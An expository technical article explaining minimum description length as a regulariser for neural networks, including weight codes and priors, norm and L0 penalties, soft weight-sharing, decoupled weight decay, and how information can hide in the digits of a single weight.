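# Minimum description length as a regulariser for neural networks, and how the code for the weights defines simplicity

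## Learning as compression

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between models of the same data. It favours the model that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model itself and whatever it fails to predict. Rissanen (1978) proposed it in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* as a way to fit models to time series, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since the early 1990s. There it acts as a regulariser, as the more common penalty on large weights does, but it defines simplicity differently.

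A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit influences the units it feeds. A network that classifies handwritten digits, for instance, takes an image and returns a probability for each of the ten labels. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is the sum, over all the examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. An example adds nothing to this sum if its correct label got probability 1, and a great deal if that probability was near zero.

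A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good predictions on new ones. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of fitting a polynomial of degree n − 1 through n data points. Such a polynomial always exists, but it typically predicts further points from the same source very badly, because it fits the random fluctuations as well as the pattern. Measures against this overfitting are called regularisation, and most often they add a term to the loss that grows with the network's complexity. Norm penalties measure complexity by the size of the weights alone, with L1 summing their absolute values and L2 their squares. MDL measures it by the number of bits needed to encode the weights.

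### Sending the labels

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes the set-up that most later work uses. A sender has the inputs and the correct outputs, while a receiver has only the inputs. They have agreed on a network's architecture but not its weights, and the sender wants the receiver to recover every output exactly.

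Suppose a sender transmits the labels of the MNIST handwritten digits to a receiver without using a network. There are 60,000 training images, and one label out of ten takes log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the labels take about 199,000 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this figure as its baseline. If both parties have the same trained network, they can use a code in which a label with probability p takes −log2 p bits. If the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 every time, each label takes about 0.15 bits and the whole set about 9,100. When the network is confidently wrong and gives the correct digit a probability of 0.001, that label takes about 10 bits, three times as many as without a network.

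The total code length, −log2 p summed over the examples, equals the cross-entropy loss, apart from at most one bit of rounding on the entire sequence. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the units can differ. A loss computed with natural logarithms is in nats, and dividing it by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits. If software reports an average per example, one also has to multiply by the number of examples. The resulting total is |D:H|, the number of bits needed to encode the data D given the network H.

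But the receiver does not have the trained network, and cannot train one without the labels. So the sender transmits the weights first, at a cost of |H| bits, and then the labels. A message of this shape, model first and data second, is a two-part code, and the agreed rule that turns the weights into bits is the weight code. The MDL objective is the length of the whole message:

|H| + |D:H|

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) note in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that minimising |H| alone produces a trivial network that fits nothing, while minimising |D:H| alone produces overfitting.

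The first term can be enormous. A million weights in the usual 32-bit format take 32 million bits, about 160 times as many as sending the MNIST labels with no network. This suggests that the format is wasteful rather than that the network has learned nothing, and Blier and Ollivier have good evidence for this reading. They used a prequential code, which transmits no weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a block of labels using the current predictions, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The MNIST labels then took about 4,100 bits, 2% of the number needed with no network, so deep networks do compress their training labels. However, the prequential code assigns no code length to the weights, so it provides no term that training could use to prefer one set of weights to another. Such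 a term requires |H|, and hence a weight code.

### Codes and priors

A weight code has to produce a string that the receiver can split back into separate weights. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives an example of how this can fail. Let the symbols A, B, C and D have the codewords 10, 110, 1 and 0. A receiver who gets 110 cannot tell whether it means B, CA or CCD. If the codewords are instead 0, 10, 110 and 111, the stream 0111010110 can only mean ADABC. This second code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver knows that a codeword is complete as soon as its last bit arrives, and the message needs no separators.

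Prefix-free codes obey a strict budget, the Kraft inequality. If the codewords have lengths L1, L2, and so on, then

2^−L1 + 2^−L2 + … ≤ 1

The proof assigns to each codeword all the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion, after the point, starts with that codeword. A codeword of length L then occupies an interval of length 2^−L. For example, the codeword 10 occupies the quarter from 0.5 to 0.75. Two intervals overlap only if one codeword is a prefix of the other, so in a prefix-free code none overlap and their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can lay the intervals side by side, longest interval first, and read off a prefix-free code. Every code that can be decoded unambiguously satisfies the same inequality, even if it is not prefix-free.

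A code that gives some networks short descriptions must therefore give others long ones. A one-bit codeword takes up half of the available code space. More generally, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that at most 2^k predictors can have a description length of k bits or less.

A codeword of length L in a prefix-free code corresponds to a probability of 2^−L, because these numbers add up to at most 1 across the code. In the other direction, any probability distribution P yields a prefix-free code in which an object x takes −log2 P(x) bits, rounded up. The rounding adds at most one bit for a whole network, so most authors ignore it and allow fractions of a bit. A prior is a probability distribution over weights that one fixes in advance. Choosing a weight code therefore means choosing a prior, and a network that takes ten bits more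 than another has a prior probability 1,024 times smaller.

Substituting probabilities for lengths in the MDL objective gives

|H| + |D:H| = −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D given H) = −log2 [P(H) × P(D given H)]

By Bayes' rule, the product in the last bracket is proportional to the probability of the network given the data. Minimising the length of the two-part message is therefore maximum a posteriori estimation, which picks the most probable network given the data and the prior. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the prior is a free choice and determines the objective's inductive bias, meaning which solutions it favours beyond what the data require.

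The equivalence is mathematical and does not commit anyone to a belief. Grünwald insists on this against critics who think MDL assumes that simple models are more likely to be true. He treats the preference for short descriptions as a strategy, which may be sensible with limited data even when the source is very complex. However, the parties have to fix the code before they see the data. Otherwise they could assign the codeword 1 to whatever data they saw and claim perfect compression.

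### A rule against a table

A small calculation shows how the second term in the description length discourages memorising. The sender and receiver share 1,000 inputs, each a different sixteen-bit string. Every input has a label of 0 or 1. In 950 cases the label equals one particular bit of the input, say the seventh, and in the other 50 noise has flipped it. The sender and receiver have agreed on three kinds of model, and the sender uses two bits to specify which kind follows.

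The first model is a lookup table that lists all 1,000 labels. The second is the rule "copy bit number k, which is right r per cent of the time", which takes 4 bits for k and 7 bits for r. The third is the same rule with r replaced by a list of exceptions, which takes 10 bits for their number and 10 bits for the position of each. Under the second model, with r = 95, a label that follows the rule takes −log2 0.95 = 0.074 bits and an exception takes −log2 0.05 = 4.32 bits, so the labels take 950 × 0.074 + 50 × 4.32 ≈ 286 bits.

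| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,002 | 0 | 1,002 |
| Rule with noise | 13 | 286 | 299 |
| Rule with a list of exceptions | 516 | 0 | 516 |

The noisy rule ranks last on cross-entropy alone, because the other two models fit the training labels perfectly, but first on total length. A more efficient code for the list could reduce the third row to about 300 bits, level with the noisy rule but not usefully below it, because noise takes roughly the same number of bits to encode in any part of the message. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. At the same rate of noise, the table gives the shorter message for fifteen labels or fewer, and only from about sixteen does the rule save more bits than it takes to state.

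Real networks show the same pattern. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, worked with strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that solves the task exactly took 139 bits to describe under their code and encoded the training strings in 1,532 bits. When they searched only for the best fit, with a limit on network size, they got a network that took 430 bits to describe and encoded the strings in 1,488. The larger network saved 44 bits on the data but needed 291 more bits to describe. Its cross-entropy on a test set was 13% above the optimum, and this understates the error because the network gave zero probability to symbols that do occur, which makes the loss infinite unless the zeros are replaced with tiny numbers.

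The limiting case is data with no pattern. Ordinary training can make a network fit random labels perfectly, which looks like learning if one watches only the training loss. No code fixed in advance can compress such labels, except by luck. Grünwald shows by a counting argument that the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a sequence of fair coin tosses is below one in a million. Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST with fake labels, using an objective that counts the information in the weights as well as the fit. The total settled at the length of the uncompressed labels, with no information in the weights. With the true labels, the total fell well below that length, and about half of the total was information in the weights.

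### The shortest program

All these totals depend on a code that somebody chose. The obvious candidate for a code that requires no choice is a general-purpose programming language, which can express any regularity a computer can exploit. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine; for a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Ten thousand bits that repeat 0001 have a very low K, since a one-line loop prints them. Ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about ten thousand, because the best program just contains the sequence. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

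No program can compute K. The argument is a version of Berry's paradox, which Bédard presents through the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables or fewer, a phrase that itself describes the number in nineteen. If a program could return K(x) for every string x, a few extra lines would make it run through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string must exist, since there are only finitely many programs up to that length. If the combined program is shorter than a million bits, it has printed a string that no program of its length can print. If it is longer, the same contradiction follows from a higher threshold, because raising the threshold past the program's length adds only a few digits to the program.

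One can still approximate K from above. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) describes running every program up to a certain length for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one that has so far halted with the right output. The estimate falls towards the true value, but one can't generally be sure when it has reached it, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general way to know whether it will ever halt.

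Rissanen's principle avoids the difficulty by replacing the set of all programs with a restricted code, one weak enough that the length of the shortest description is always computable. For points on a graph, a description in such a code might give the degree of a polynomial, then its coefficients to a chosen number of digits, then the deviations of the points from the curve. Grünwald concedes that some regular data will look random under a restricted code. For example, a code for polynomials will not compress the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

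The restriction also brings back the choice of code that K seemed to remove, but only for |H|. For |D:H|, Grünwald argues that −log2 of the probability is the only reasonable length, because with any other length MDL would in some cases select the wrong model however much data it had. No comparable argument fixes |H|, and Grünwald notes that the length of the same hypothesis "can be very large under one code, but quite short under another".

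This problem is acute for neural networks because their weights are real numbers. An arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits, so Hinton and van Camp first round the weights. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, note that coding always requires discretisation. Even after rounding, a weight's length depends on the code. In the 32-bit format, 1/3 and 1/100 have the same length, and |H| depends only on the number of weights. If codewords grow longer with distance from zero, 1/100 is simpler than 1/3. Lan and colleagues use a code that writes each weight as a fraction, which makes 1/3 simpler. Which of these codes, if any, identifies the networks that have found the rule?

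## L1 and L2 penalties read as codes for weights

Anyone who trains a network with an L2 penalty is implicitly using a code for the weights. The code length is an L2 penalty plus a constant if the prior over the weights is Gaussian, and an L1 penalty plus a constant if the prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

### From a bell curve to a sum of squares

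The sender and receiver first agree on a grid with spacing t, so that every weight is a whole multiple of t. They also agree on a Gaussian centred on zero, with standard deviation s (its width). The height of this curve at a value w is

exp(−w²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π))

The probability of a grid point is the area of the strip of width t around it. If t is much smaller than s, the strip is practically a rectangle, and its area is the height times t. Hinton and van Camp take minus the logarithm of this product, which in bits is

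bits for w = w²/(2s² ln 2) + log2(s√(2π)/t)

The first term grows with the square of the weight. The second is the same for every weight, so it adds up to W × log2(s√(2π)/t) over a network with W weights. If s, t and W are fixed, training cannot change this total, so we can drop it and minimise the loss plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights.

The Laplace prior has height exp(−|w|/b)/(2b), where b sets its width, and the same steps give

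bits for w = |w|/(b ln 2) + log2(2b/t)

Graves derives both penalties this way in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*. The lengths below are in bits, with s = 1, b = 1 and a grid spacing of 2^−10.

| Weight | Gaussian code | Laplace code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.33 | 11.00 |
| 0.5 | 11.51 | 11.72 |
| 1 | 12.05 | 12.44 |
| 10 | 83.46 | 25.43 |
| 127 | 11,646 | 194 |

Both codes use few bits for weights near zero, but they differ in how many they use for large weights. Under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a weight of 127 has almost zero probability, so encoding it takes more bits than encoding a thousand ordinary weights on a coarser grid. The Laplace distribution's tail falls off more slowly, so the same weight takes fewer bits.

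The order reverses close to zero. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0 saves 0.14 bits under the Laplace code but only 0.007 under the Gaussian, which is flat at its peak. This is why L1 tends to push weights to exactly zero, whereas L2 tends to leave many small ones. The Gaussian code also gives the same length to one weight of 1 as to a hundred weights of 0.1, because the squares add up to the same total. Under the Laplace code, the single weight takes 13 fewer bits.

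### The coefficient selects the codebook

Training software usually minimises the mean loss per example, in nats, plus a coefficient λ times the sum of squares. On the total loss over N examples, the penalty is therefore λN times the sum of squares. In nats, the Gaussian code gives each weight a length of w²/(2s²), apart from the constant. The two expressions agree when

s² = 1/(2λN)

The corresponding result for L1 is b = 1/(λN). Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of the L2 penalty, in which case s² = 1/(λN).

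So λ, which people usually treat as the strength of regularisation, also specifies which Gaussian the sender and receiver have agreed on. With the 60,000 MNIST images, λ = 10^−4 means a width s of about 0.29, and λ = 10^−6 means about 2.9. A weaker penalty therefore corresponds to a wider prior, which shortens the codes for large weights but, by the Kraft inequality, must lengthen the codes for small ones. If s rises from 1 to 100, the code for a weight of 127 shrinks from 11,646 bits to about 19, but the code for a weight of 0 grows from 11.3 bits to 18.

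The formula also shows that the same λ stands for different priors on datasets of different sizes. With 600 images instead of 60,000, λ = 10^−4 means a width of 2.9 rather than 0.29. To keep the prior fixed, λ must be inversely proportional to the number of images, because the sender transmits the weights only once, however many labels follow. Graves applies the same reasoning within a training run. If the optimiser works through the data in B batches, the loss for each batch should include only 1/B of the code length of the weights.

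When the outputs are numbers rather than labels, Hinton and van Camp encode the network's errors with a second Gaussian, which yields the ordinary squared-error loss. Only the ratio of the two variances then matters, so they recommend choosing the width by trying several ratios and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This is sensible, but it selects the code by how well the network predicts rather than by message length.

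The width s can instead adapt to the weights during training. The Gaussian code is shortest when s² equals the mean of the squared weights. The term log2(s√(2π)/t) then varies with the weights. Shrinking all the weights shrinks s, which shortens every codeword, and the formula sets no lower limit on the code length because it assumes that t stays much smaller than s.

Graves tried this on a speech recognition task with a recurrent network of 139,536 weights. With fixed priors, the test error rate was 27.4% for L2 and 26.0% for L1, against 27.1% with no penalty. When Graves adapted both the centre and the width of the prior, the error rose to 35.1% for the Gaussian and 49.0% for the Laplace. When he adapted only the centre, the errors were 28.0% for the Gaussian and 25.4% for the Laplace, so adapting the width seems to have raised the error, plausibly through runaway shrinkage.

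### Digits, counts and repetitions

A weight of 512/1,024 needs one binary digit after the point and a weight of 513/1,024 needs ten, but their lengths under the Gaussian code differ by less than a thousandth of a bit because it encodes every weight to the full precision of the grid. Hinton and van Camp call this "a terrible waste of bits", since many weights could be far coarser without much effect on the predictions. They went on to develop a code for noisy weights that uses more bits for more precise weights.

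Abudy and colleagues raise a related objection, that small weights can "smuggle" information in their later digits. The grid has about 2,000 points between −1 and 1, so a weight in this range can carry 11 bits of arbitrary information, including memorised labels. Yet the L2 penalty varies by at most 0.72 bits across the range. A thousand such weights could therefore hold 11,000 bits with a total penalty of at most 721 bits.

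The full Gaussian code does count those digits, in its constant 11.3 bits per weight. That constant is the same whether or not the network uses the digits, so training cannot shorten the code by doing without them.

The same constant is the only part of the code that depends on the number of weights. For a million weights, all zero, it comes to 11.3 million bits, or 57 times the length of the uncompressed MNIST labels. Graves notes that the constant usually prevents the network from compressing the data under this scheme. If the optimiser succeeds, L2 training finds the shortest message for a given architecture and codebook, but that message is typically much longer than the data. L2 training also gives no reason to prefer a network with fewer weights, unless one restores the constant before comparing architectures.

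The code also does not exploit repetition. If a thousand weights all equal 0.731, each takes 11.7 bits, although the sender could state the value once and refer back to it.

### Soft weight-sharing

Nowlan and Hinton (1992), in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, made repeated values cheap by replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. Each component j has its own centre μ_j, width σ_j and share π_j of the total probability, and the prior is

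p(w) = π_1 × Gaussian(w; μ_1, σ_1) + π_2 × Gaussian(w; μ_2, σ_2) + …

A weight takes −log2(t × p(w)) bits, so its code is short if it lies near the centre of a narrow component with a large share of the probability. For example, suppose one component has centre 0.731, width 0.01 and half of the probability. On the same grid as before, a weight of 0.731 takes 5.7 bits, less than half the number it takes under the single Gaussian.

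Training adjusts the centres, widths and shares together with the weights. Each component pulls the weights it accounts for towards its centre, more strongly as it narrows. The components start wide, and the grouping is loose. As they narrow, the weights settle into clusters, and the task influences which weights end up together.

Their conference paper, *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, reports two tests. In the first, a network received a string of ten random bits and a copy rotated by one place, and had to tell whether the rotation was left or right. The network had 101 weights and only 100 training examples. Over ten runs, the average accuracy on new examples was 67% without regularisation, 84% when training stopped at the best result on held-out data, and 90% with weight elimination, a penalty that shrinks small weights but mostly leaves large ones alone. Using a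 mixture of ten Gaussians gave 97%.

The weights of the trained networks in this test had no significant cluster at zero, so a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero would have been the wrong prior for the task. In the second test, predicting the yearly number of sunspots, the learned mixture was quite close to one narrow and one broad Gaussian, both centred on zero. The improvement over weight elimination was smaller, with a relative error of 0.072 against 0.086. The older weight-elimination figure came from a single run. Neither test included a plain L2 penalty, so they don't show directly how much the mixture improves on the ordinary Gaussian code.

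The mixture also probably did not succeed by compressing the data. The 100 training labels in the rotation task were binary, so the sender could have transmitted them in 100 bits. A message that describes 101 weights and ten Gaussians is almost certainly longer. Since even the best network gave little or no compression, the benefit must have come from how the code ranked the networks.

The receiver does not know a learned code in advance, so the description length should include the bits needed to send it. Hinton and van Camp leave these bits out for their mixture. This is harmless when the mixture has few parameters compared with the number of weights, but Graves warns that a prior with too many parameters can itself encode information about the data, and then compression no longer implies that the network will generalise.

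Twenty-five years later, Ullrich, Meeds and Welling used the same method to make networks smaller. In *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017), they retrained already trained networks under a mixture of 17 Gaussians, one of them fixed at zero with a mixing proportion of 99.9%, and then replaced each weight with the centre of its cluster. The file stores only a short table of centres and, for each weight, a reference into it. With 16 centres, a reference takes 4 bits instead of 32. Together with efficient storage of the zeros, this made one small MNIST network 162 times smaller, while its error rose from 0.88% to 0.97%. A larger image network with 2.7 million weights became 45 times smaller, but its error rose from 6.5% to 8.5%. The method was too slow for a network with 138 million weights.

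Their training objective was not a message length either, because they multiplied the code length of the weights by 0.005. A bit used to encode the weights therefore counted 1/200 as much as a bit used to encode the labels. This factor would be equivalent to choosing a wider Gaussian if the weights were coded with a single Gaussian of fixed width, but it changes the objective itself when they are coded with a mixture that adapts during training.

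### Counting the weights that are not zero

The L0 penalty is a coefficient times the number of non-zero weights, so a weight of 127 adds as much to the penalty as a weight of 0.01. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, point out that L0 therefore does not shrink the weights it keeps, whereas L1 produces zeros by shrinking all the weights.

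The L0 penalty corresponds to a code that lists the positions of the non-zero weights, then their values on a uniform grid. In a network with a million weights, of which 10,000 are non-zero, there are about 2^80,800 ways to choose the positions, so encoding them takes about 80,800 bits, or 8 per non-zero weight. If the values lie between −1 and 1 on the grid with spacing 1/1,024, each takes another 11 bits. The total is about 191,000 bits, compared with 11.3 million for the Gaussian code. This is slightly less than the 199,000 bits of the MNIST labels, but it leaves only about 8,500 bits to encode the labels themselves.

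The same lengths follow from a prior that puts 99% of its probability on exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over the grid. A zero then takes 0.01 bits and a non-zero weight takes 17.6 bits. The difference is the L0 coefficient expressed in bits. Statisticians call this kind of prior "spike and slab", and Louizos and colleagues derive their method from one.

Two older criteria for choosing statistical models are also L0 penalties with particular coefficients. The Akaike criterion adds 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion adds ½ log2 N bits per parameter, where N is the number of examples. For 60,000 examples, this is 7.9 bits.

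The addresses need not get longer as the network grows. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, first deletes every unit whose incoming weights are all zero. The k non-zero weights that remain then fit into matrices with at most about k rows and columns, so an address takes about log2 k bits, however large the original network was. This bound on address length is one half of a theorem that links weight norms to program length.

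Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, argue that L0 has a special status among penalties. A sender who uses a prior also has to describe that prior, which requires a further prior, and so on. They say the regress stops at a uniform distribution over a finite grid, which needs no further specification. Every active weight then takes the same number of bits, so the description length is proportional to the number of active weights.

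The regress is real, but a uniform grid may not end it, because somebody still has to choose the grid's range and spacing. Abudy and colleagues note that if the spacing can be arbitrarily fine, a network could store an entire corpus in the digits of one weight, and L0 would still count only one weight. Counting non-zero weights also misses savings possible with other codes. The clustered networks of Ullrich and colleagues, for example, had far shorter descriptions than they would have needed if each non-zero weight were stored at full precision.

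Barth and von Petersenn found experimental support for L0 in one setting. They trained "student" networks on data generated by a smaller, sparse "teacher" network, and the students they compressed learned from fewer examples and generalised better. The test suited L0, which favours sparse networks, because a sparse network had generated the data.

The main practical obstacle to penalising the number of non-zero weights is optimisation. This number jumps when a weight reaches zero and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient doesn't show which weights to remove. A network with W weights also has 2^W possible sets of non-zero weights, too many to search unless the network is tiny. Louizos and colleagues attach a random gate to each weight and penalise the probability that the gate is open, which varies smoothly.

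### Decoupled weight decay

The equivalence between the L2 penalty and the Gaussian code concerns the minimum of an objective, but the procedure used to train most large networks today does not minimise that objective.

Each step of plain stochastic gradient descent subtracts α times the slope of the loss from a weight, where α is the learning rate. The L2 penalty adds λw² to the loss. The slope of this penalty is 2λw, so each step also multiplies the weight by 1 − 2αλ. This is why people call the L2 penalty "weight decay", and the two are equivalent for this optimiser.

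Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's slope by a running measure of how large that slope has recently been. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's pull towards zero. A weight whose slopes are typically a hundred times larger then decays about a hundred times more slowly. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed shrinking all weights by the same proportion in a separate step without this division. On image classification, their version, AdamW, had a test error about 15% lower, in relative terms, than Adam with L2. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), AdamW has become the default in many frameworks.

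Loshchilov and Hutter also prove that no L2 coefficient makes an optimiser of this kind take the same steps as decoupled decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) extends the point to gradient descent with momentum, which averages the slope over recent steps. If Adam's divisors were fixed, AdamW would still correspond to a Gaussian code with a separate width for each weight, narrower where the slopes are large. But the divisors change at every step and depend on the training labels, so the sender and receiver could not agree on such a code beforehand. Musat therefore says that decoupled decay breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation.

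If AdamW converges, its weight decay acts as a limit on the largest weight rather than as an L2 penalty. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so its step for each weight is at most about 1 before the learning rate is applied. A decay of λw can balance such a step only if |w| is no larger than about 1/λ. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that AdamW can converge only to points that satisfy the optimality conditions for the loss under a limit on the largest weight, and *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives that limit as 1/λ.

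In coding terms, this limit on the weights is a uniform prior. All values within the limit have codewords of the same length, and values outside it have no codeword. At a common setting of λ = 0.01, weights can range from −100 to 100, and each takes 17.6 bits on the grid with spacing 1/1,024. Real training runs often stop well before they converge, though, so the decay may still favour small weights in practice.

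Chen and colleagues go further and apply the decay only to weights that the optimiser is already moving towards zero. Their method leaves the minima of the loss unchanged and uses weight size only to choose among them. It therefore never accepts a worse fit for a simpler network, which is the central trade-off in the MDL objective. It still gave lower validation loss than ordinary decoupled decay in language models of up to 2 billion weights.

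Aitchison's *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (2018) gives a different Bayesian account of decoupled decay. It treats the best value of each weight as something that changes whenever the other weights change. The decay expresses an assumption about how that best value drifts from one step to the next. This explains the form of the update, but it supplies no fixed prior over finished networks, and so no |H|.

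Hinton and van Camp thought that weight decay vindicated a crude form of MDL because it improves generalisation, which counted in favour of the Gaussian code. Later work weakens this argument. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) conclude that weight decay in modern networks is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps by changing the course of training. They found that it lowers the training loss in large language models, which see most of their data about once, whereas a penalty that worked by trading fit for simplicity should raise it.

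## A code for fractions, and why a small weight can be complex

A Gaussian or Laplace code gives longer codewords to weights further from zero. In the code that Lan and colleagues use, the length depends instead on how many digits it takes to write the weight as a ratio of two whole numbers, so 127 is simpler than 0.02234. The code comes from their earlier work on networks that learn formal languages (sets of strings that obey an exact rule), *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). Abudy and colleagues also use it to measure their networks.

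### From a fraction to bits

The sender first writes the weight as a fraction in lowest terms, such as 2/5. The codeword starts with one bit for the sign, and the numerator and denominator follow. Both go through the same prefix-free code for whole numbers, which Lan and colleagues take from Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. It starts with as many 1s as the number has binary digits, continues with a 0 as a separator, and ends with the digits themselves. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so its codeword is 11010. The number 5 is 101, so its codeword is 1110101. With a 1 for the plus sign, the weight 2/5 becomes

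1 11010 1110101

The receiver doesn't need the spaces. After the sign, two 1s and a 0 mean that the numerator has two digits, which are the next two bits. Three 1s and a 0 then mean that the denominator has three digits, which are the next three bits. Any bits after those belong to the next weight.

A whole number with b binary digits therefore takes 2b + 1 bits. (The formula Lan and colleagues print for the number of leading 1s, ⌈log2 n⌉, gives one too few when n is a power of two, but their worked example has the right number.) The table adds up the bits for the sign, numerator and denominator of five weights, and gives the square of each weight for comparison.

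| Weight | Fraction | Bits | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | 1 |
| 2/5 | 2/5 | 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 | 0.16 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 | 0.01 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 1 + 15 + 3 = 19 | 16,129 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 | 0.0005 |

The weight 0.02234, an example from Abudy and colleagues, has the smallest square but the longest codeword. The weight 1 has the shortest codeword, but only 127 has a larger square. The two rankings are not exact opposites, since 127 is more complex than 1 in both. But its codeword is only 12 bits longer than that of 1, while its L2 penalty is 16,129 times as large.

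Doubling a whole number adds two bits, so the prior behind the code gives a number n a probability roughly proportional to 1/n². This probability falls off far more slowly than a Gaussian, under which 127 took 11,646 bits at a standard deviation of 1. A number and its reciprocal have codewords of the same length, so 1/127 takes 19 bits, the same as 127. The code needs no grid, because any fraction has a codeword and the sender uses as many digits as the weight requires.

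### Units, connections and the number 127

To reconstruct a network, the receiver needs to know where each weight goes. For networks of arbitrary shape, the message therefore also states the number of units and each unit's type, bias (a constant added to its input) and activation function (the function it applies to that input). It then lists the connections and marks each as forward or recurrent (carrying a value over to the next time step). An absent connection takes no bits, so deleting a unit shortens the message by the unit's own entry and the entries for every connection to and from it.

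Lan and colleagues had less to encode for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network whose memory cells have gates that control what they keep. Its wiring is fixed, so the sender states only the number of hidden units and then every weight in order. With three hidden units, and three symbols as inputs and outputs, the network has 108 weights and biases. Even a zero takes 7 bits in this code, if 0 counts as a one-digit number, so the message has at least 761 bits. A fourth hidden unit would add 51 weights and at least 359 bits.

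These lengths matter when building a network by hand. Lan and colleagues constructed an LSTM that recognises strings of a's followed by equally many b's. It has to count the a's without error, so the gate that preserves its memory must stay at 1. A gate's output approaches 1 as its input grows, so any large input will do. They chose 127, the largest number with seven binary digits, because 128 would take two more bits. The network has thirteen weights of 127 or −127 and three of 254, so the choice saves 32 bits over using 128 and 256. These sixteen weights take 310 bits in total, while their squares add up to 403,225.

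An even shorter code was probably possible. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gate's output already rounds to exactly 1 when its input is 31, and encoding 31 takes 15 bits instead of 19. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could shorten their network further.

### A book in the digits of one weight

The earlier objection that small weights can hide information in their later digits extends to a general argument against norm penalties:

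1. A weight between 0 and 1 can hold a text of any length in its digits.
2. A network of fixed size can read those digits back.
3. A norm penalty depends only on a weight's size, so this weight adds less to the penalty than a weight of 1 does, however long the text.
4. A network can therefore memorise any amount of data while its norm penalty stays below a fixed bound, and no such penalty rules out memorisation.

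*Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives the example of storing *War and Peace* in a single weight. A computer stores a novel as a string of bits, and putting "0." in front of the string turns it into a number below 1. At eight bits per character, three million characters give a weight with 24 million binary digits. Adding zeros right after the point makes the weight arbitrarily small while preserving the whole text.

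Reading the digits back takes very little machinery. Suppose the weight is 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875. Doubling it gives 1.375. The whole part, 1, is the first digit, and 0.375 remains. Doubling again gives 0.75, so the second digit is 0. Two more doublings give 1.5 and then 1, so the last two digits are 1 and 1. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, stores 50 numbers this way, at 8 bits each, in one parameter of 400 binary digits. He also gives a smooth formula that does the same job,

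f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

where x is the position of a sample in the list, τ is the number of bits per sample, and α is the one parameter, always between 0 and 1. With suitable values of α, the formula draws animals, plays a recording of "Hello world" and produces small colour pictures. It has learned nothing from any of them, and Boué shows that its continuation of a time series is worthless.

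Lan and colleagues give a different example, which goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag, of a number that works as a stack (a list where one adds and removes items only at the top). Each item is a bit, and a bit w in position i from the top contributes (2w + 1)/4^i to the number. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To add an item, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. To remove the 1, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 1/4, the number for a stack that holds a single 0. The number stays below 1 however deep the stack gets, but its length under the fraction code grows from 21 bits for 13/16 by about 8 bits for each further item.

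The stored novel bears on regularisation, but the stack only illustrates that size and information can differ. As Lan and colleagues point out, constructions like the stack keep the number in an activation, a value that the network computes while it runs, and not in a weight. The earlier work by Lan and colleagues includes such a network for matched brackets of two kinds, which keeps its stack of open brackets as a single whole number in base 3. Neither a norm penalty nor |H| counts activations, and |H| should not count them, because the receiver can recompute them from the inputs.

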